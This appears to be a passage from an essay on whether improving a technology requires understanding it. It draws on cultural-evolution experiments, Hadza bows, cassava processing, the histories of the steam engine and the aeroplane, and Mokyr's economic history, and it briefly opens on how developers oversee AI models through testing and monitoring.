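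Knowledge of a model's internals is therefore useful mainly for finding out which tests to believe, and researchers still have to check it against the model's behaviour. Tests and internal evidence can both be wrong in the same direction, so developers also need to watch what models do after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 interviews with experts, treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents as parts of one system of oversight. Monitoring lets developers observe models under the conditions that matter, but by then a failure can do real harm.

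## Whether improving a technology requires understanding it

Monitoring can show developers that a model is failing, but someone then has to change it. People improved tools for thousands of years before they could explain how the tools worked. Psychologists have studied in the laboratory how far improvement can go without such an explanation, and economic historians have studied the same question using the Industrial Revolution.

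### A wheel that students made faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with students in Lille, France. The students had to make a wheel roll down a sloping track about a metre long as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could set at any of 12 distances from the axle, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

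The wheel is easier to set spinning when its weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start if the top and right-hand weights are further out, because gravity then helps to turn it. The best arrangement is a compromise between the two.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed on their last two arrangements, with the speeds, to the next student in the chain. On their last try, the first students averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

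After building their wheels, the students looked at pictures of ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested whether they knew the effect of moving the weights inwards, and the other five tested the effect of unbalancing the wheel. The first students averaged 4.60 right answers out of 10 and the fifth averaged 4.47, while choosing at random would give 3.3. The students knew a little about the wheel, but the fifth students, who built the fastest wheels, knew no more than the first, who had started from nothing.

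In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next one. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both effects, while 32 received one that covered a single effect and 18 received an irrelevant one.

A theory about one effect narrowed what students tried. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on questions about that effect and worse on questions about balance. Students with a theory about balance showed the opposite pattern. In the chains without theories, students who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge. So the theories probably did harm by keeping students from trying wheels that would have taught them about the other effect.

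However, the students placed the weights in helpful positions much more often than chance would explain. The experiment therefore shows that a wheel can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same, but not that people with no understanding would have done as well. A comparison with a computer that moved the weights at random would have helped to separate these two claims.

### Two attempts to repeat the experiment

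François Osiurak's team in Lyon doubted the test of understanding because "no difference" was never the right answer, as they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost points by choosing it. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment with longer tests that left out this option, and this time understanding rose along with speed.

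The misleading option probably cannot explain the whole difference. It would have lowered everyone's score, but later students could still have outscored earlier ones if they had understood more. A ten-question test may have been too crude to detect a small improvement.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people. Scores on the original pairs of wheels were unrelated to wheel speed. But the researchers also graded people's written theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose by about 0.4 with each of the first four people in a chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

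This is a fair complaint, but the Gothenburg result doesn't show that better theories made the wheels faster. People later in a chain inherited better wheels as well as theories, so the wheels and the theories could both have improved even if nobody used the theories. The fifth people in the chains wrote worse theories, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, complained that most accounts of how technology improves concentrate on social learning and neglect people's ability to reason about objects. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, replied that they had claimed a technology can improve without its users understanding it better, not that reasoning plays no role. They also pointed out that nobody has time to work everything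 out alone. An Inuit hunter needs warm clothes and harpoons as well as a kayak, and would not survive long enough to reinvent them all.

The Lyon result does not contradict this claim, because understanding can rise in one experiment and stay flat in another. But the claim is less interesting if understanding and the technology usually improve together.

Part of the dispute is about words. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes notes that Osiurak and two colleagues first treat "causal understanding" and "technical reasoning" as the same thing, then describe technical reasoning as only one kind of causal reasoning. Technical reasoning might be ordinary reasoning applied to tools, or a special way of thinking that evolved alongside them. Heyes thinks the evidence shows only that people in modern Western societies tend to reason when they handle tools. The rival account, based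 on copying, is just as vague about what happens in the copier's mind.

The wheel experiments have the same problem. Picking the faster of two wheels, writing down a rule and having a hunch about where to put a weight are different abilities, and someone may have one without the others. If understanding means being able to predict what an untried system will do, asking people to pick the faster wheel comes closest to measuring it. The Lille and Gothenburg results suggest that wheels can improve without people getting better at predicting which is faster.

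### Hadza bows and cassava

Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, among the Hadza of Tanzania, because students who spend twenty minutes with an unfamiliar wheel are poor substitutes for people who depend on a tool for food. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own as young as three.

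Harris, Boyd and Wood asked bow-makers how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was whether the arrow would fly faster if the bow took more strength to draw, or if the string sat further from the wood. They compared the answers with the results of experiments and engineering research. The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did no better than younger ones, and no small group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom.

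This is good evidence that people can keep making an excellent tool while only partly understanding why it works, but weaker evidence about how the bow developed, since nobody can interview its inventors. Bow-makers may also have a feel for the wood that guides their carving but that they can't describe when asked.

Cassava, a starchy root, shows why it can be dangerous to change a tradition that nobody understands. Bitter varieties release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then separate the liquid from the solids. They boil the liquid to drink, but leave the solids to sit for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a cook who judged by results might reasonably drop the other steps.

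The harm from skipping a step in processing cassava could take years to appear, so a cook would have trouble connecting the two. *Cyanide and the human brain* (2016) describes populations that live mainly on cassava and often have cyanide in their blood. Long-term effects include konzo, an irreversible paralysis, and difficulty with some kinds of thinking. *Chronic poisoning by hydrogen cyanide in cassava and its prevention in Africa* calls properly processed cassava a safe and cheap source of energy. According to Henrich, the tradition protects people from a danger that none of them has identified.

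Some retellings exaggerate how blindly cooks follow custom. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* quotes one that describes people who "just blindly imitate ancestral customs". But cooks can quickly tell from bitterness and stomach trouble that something is wrong. Only the steps that prevent slow poisoning are hard to learn from experience.

Copying is also a poor guide when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or surroundings. A family short of water cannot tell from the traditional cassava recipe which steps it can safely shorten. An enzyme in the root helps release the cyanide, so the chemist Howard Bradbury suggested another option, wetting cassava flour and spreading it in a thin layer for a few hours.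 This gives the enzyme time to act and lets the gas escape before anyone cooks the flour.

### The science behind the steam engine and the aeroplane

In 2017 LeCun defended neural networks by listing inventions that came before the theory that explained them. The history of the steam engine and the aeroplane partly supports his argument, but their makers had more science to draw on than his list suggests.

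Early steam engines depended on the discovery that air has weight. Evangelista Torricelli demonstrated this in the 1640s with a tube of mercury. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out of a sphere made of two metal halves, and teams of horses could not pull the halves apart. Denis Papin proposed in 1690 that condensing steam under a piston would create a vacuum, and the atmosphere would then push the piston down. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 worked this way on a scale large enough to drain mines. It is unclear how much of this research Newcomen, an ironmonger, knew about.

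In the 1760s James Watt measured how much steam a model of Newcomen's engine used. Most of it was wasted, because each jet of cold water cooled the cylinder and the next steam had to heat it again. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. This took careful experiments and some knowledge of heat, but not thermodynamics, as Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first theory of heat engines until 1824.

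Later improvements to steam engines in Cornwall resembled the wheel experiment. From 1811, mine managers published monthly reports on the design of their engines and how much water each raised per bushel of coal. Engineers could copy the best designs and try changes of their own. By the 1840s, the average engine did roughly three times as much work with the same amount of coal, although physicists still disagreed about what heat was.

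Thermodynamics later showed how much room for improvement was left. For any engine that works between a hot and a cold temperature,

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 150°C and condenses it at 40°C can turn at most 1 − 313/423, or 26%, of the heat into work. At 800°C the limit is 71%. Rudolf Diesel used this theory in the 1890s to plan an engine that would reach much higher temperatures by compressing air. The first plan did not work, and Diesel had to change it considerably through trial and error. But the theory had given him a reason to try a different kind of engine.

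The Wright brothers also had some science when they began building gliders. They used an existing formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

In the lift equation, *k* is a constant for air, and the lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. They worked out from their own flights that the accepted value of *k*, 0.005, should be about 0.0033, so earlier calculations had overestimated lift by about half. They then built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of up to 200 small model wings. With these figures they designed a successful glider in 1902 and flew a powered aeroplane in 1903.

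LeCun is right that the aeroplane came before a good theory of flight. When the Wrights first flew in 1903, physicists were only beginning to explain mathematically why a wing produces lift, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of a complete wing came more than ten years later. But the Wrights could already predict roughly how much lift an untried wing would produce, whereas developers usually cannot predict even roughly how an untried neural network will perform.

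LeCun also lists radio, because it came before information theory. But James Clerk Maxwell had predicted electromagnetic waves from theory in the 1860s, more than 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in a laboratory. For most inventions, some theory came earlier and another came later. The order of dates therefore shows little about whether an invention depended on theory unless one also asks which theories the inventors used.

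### Mokyr on knowing how and knowing why

The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on why inventions before about 1800 did not lead to lasting growth. He distinguishes *prescriptive knowledge*, such as a recipe or a set of instructions, from *propositional knowledge*, which describes regularities in nature that explain why the recipe works (Nobel Prize, *From stagnation to sustained growth*, 2025).

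Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen mostly knew what worked but not why, and scholars developed theories with little contact with craftsmen. Europe gained windmills and the printing press, but income per person in Britain and Sweden hardly grew from the early 14th century to the early 18th. Mokyr attributes this to the difficulty of building on an invention without knowing why it works. People also waste effort on projects that theory would rule out, such as perpetual motion machines. Once craftsmen and scientists began to learn from each other, they could use better theories to improve machines and find new theoretical questions by studying those machines. Since the early 19th century, growth in many industrial countries has been close to 2% a year, enough to double income in about 35 years.

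In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that blowing air through molten iron would burn off carbon and turn the iron into steel. Companies bought the right to use the process, but much of their steel was brittle because their iron contained more phosphorus than the iron Bessemer had happened to use. In the 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, who knew some chemistry, lined the furnace with a material that made it possible to remove the phosphorus. Steelmakers could then use large deposits of ore that had been unsuitable. Bessemer's early success was sound evidence of how well his process performed, but only for the kind of iron he had tested.

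A main criticism of Mokyr's account is that some of the inventions that began the Industrial Revolution needed hardly any science. James Hargreaves, a weaver, invented the spinning jenny, which let one person spin several threads at once. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that such machines appeared in Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines. In countries with low wages, the same machine might have cost more than it saved.

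Mokyr's supporters can reply that useful knowledge includes what mechanics know about gears and metals, as well as formal science. But if any practical insight counts as knowing why, it is hard to imagine an invention that would count against the theory. A better reply is that science mattered more for keeping growth going, as chemistry did in steelmaking, than for starting it. This is also hard to test, because wages, trade, education and political institutions were changing at the same time.

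### When the parts of an invention interact

Patents provide many more cases to compare. In *Science as a map in technological search*, Fleming and Sorenson (2004) treat invention as a search through possible combinations of parts. They argue that science helps most when the parts interact strongly, so that changing one alters the effects of the others.

The Lille wheel shows why interaction between parts matters. If each weight affected the speed independently, a student could test the 12 positions on each of the four spokes separately and find the best wheel in 48 tries. If the best position for each weight depended unpredictably on all the others, the student might have to test all 20,736 arrangements. With ten spokes, the 48 tries would become 120, and the 20,736 arrangements would become about 62 billion.

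Interactions between parts can also cause someone who keeps only the changes that help to miss a better design. Suppose a machine scores 10, replacing either of two parts alone lowers its score to 6, and replacing both raises it to 20. Anyone who tries one change at a time will reject both new parts. A theory of how the parts work together can give an inventor a reason to try both at once, or to continue after the first attempts fail.

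Fleming and Sorenson tested the idea on American patents. They treated an invention as drawing on science if its patent cited scientific papers, and measured its importance by later patents' citations of it. They estimated how strongly its parts interact from how easily earlier inventors had combined similar parts. The benefit linked to science was largest where the parts interacted most. The measures are crude, partly because lawyers and patent examiners add some citations to papers the inventor may not have used. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that science caused the success, because companies that employ scientists may also differ from others in ways that help them invent.

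The inkjet printer is a good example of a technology whose parts interact strongly. The ink's chemistry, the layout of the tiny heaters and the shape of the electrical pulse all affected one another. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts that several large companies spent millions of dollars on inkjet printing and got only fragile, unreliable machines. A team at Hewlett-Packard succeeded after studying how bubbles form in very hot liquids.

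Trial and error can also solve such problems if each trial takes little time and money and gives a clear result. To develop the light bulb, Thomas Edison's laboratory tried about 1,000 combinations of materials, voltages and shapes, and only had to see how long each bulb stayed lit. Drug companies can test huge numbers of chemicals cheaply, but a test on cells is often a poor guide to what a drug will do in a patient. Neural networks have millions of weights that interact strongly, yet training works because a computer can score every small change quickly and exactly. The success of training is therefore weak evidence that trial and error would work as well in fields where a single test takes years.

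### Improving a design and finding a new one

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, later distinguished between improving a tool that uses a fixed set of physical effects and adding a new effect. This distinction accounts for much of the evidence above. The students in Lille could only move four weights, so their wheel could never go faster than about 154 metres an hour, however long they continued. Adding a motor would have removed that limit, but the experiment did not allow it.

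Selection can greatly improve a technology within a fixed set of options. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to the familiar f shape, which doubled the power of the air vibrating inside. Over the next two centuries, the holes grew about 30% longer and the power rose by roughly another 60%. Derex reports that the pace of change is consistent with makers copying instruments slightly inaccurately and people keeping the louder ones, although some makers may have experimented on purpose.

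Adding a new effect is often harder, because it may bring no benefit until someone combines it with other things. Anyone can notice that a bent branch springs back, but this doesn't help with hunting until the branch is combined with a string and an arrow. Somebody had to see a use for it and spend time on versions that did not yet work, which Derex thinks probably requires reasoning about causes. Once the bow existed, people who, like the Hadza, understood only some of it could improve it through copying and small changes.

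Some new effects come from accidents rather than theory. People who lived near fires could have noticed that heat hardens wood and makes some foods easier to digest. Sheskin discovered thalidomide's effect on leprosy while trying to help a patient sleep, and Thompson's evolved circuit used physical effects that nobody had planned. Accidents like these are most useful when the benefit is immediate and easy to see.

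It can also be hard to say what counts as a new effect. Watt's engine used condensing steam and air pressure, just as Newcomen's did, but the separate condenser was a large change. In a laboratory, the experimenter fixes the options in advance, whereas an engineer may not know what they are.

People who rely only on trial and error may not know when to stop. If a design no longer improves, it may have reached the limit of what its materials allow, or they may not have found the right change yet. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of Lord Corporation, an American manufacturer that spent years in the 1980s trying to make shock absorbers with a fluid that thickens in an electric field. One of its engineers then calculated that the fluid would be impractical even at its best. The company switched to fluids that respond to magnets, and after more trial and error it sold absorbers for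 cars, buildings and artificial legs.
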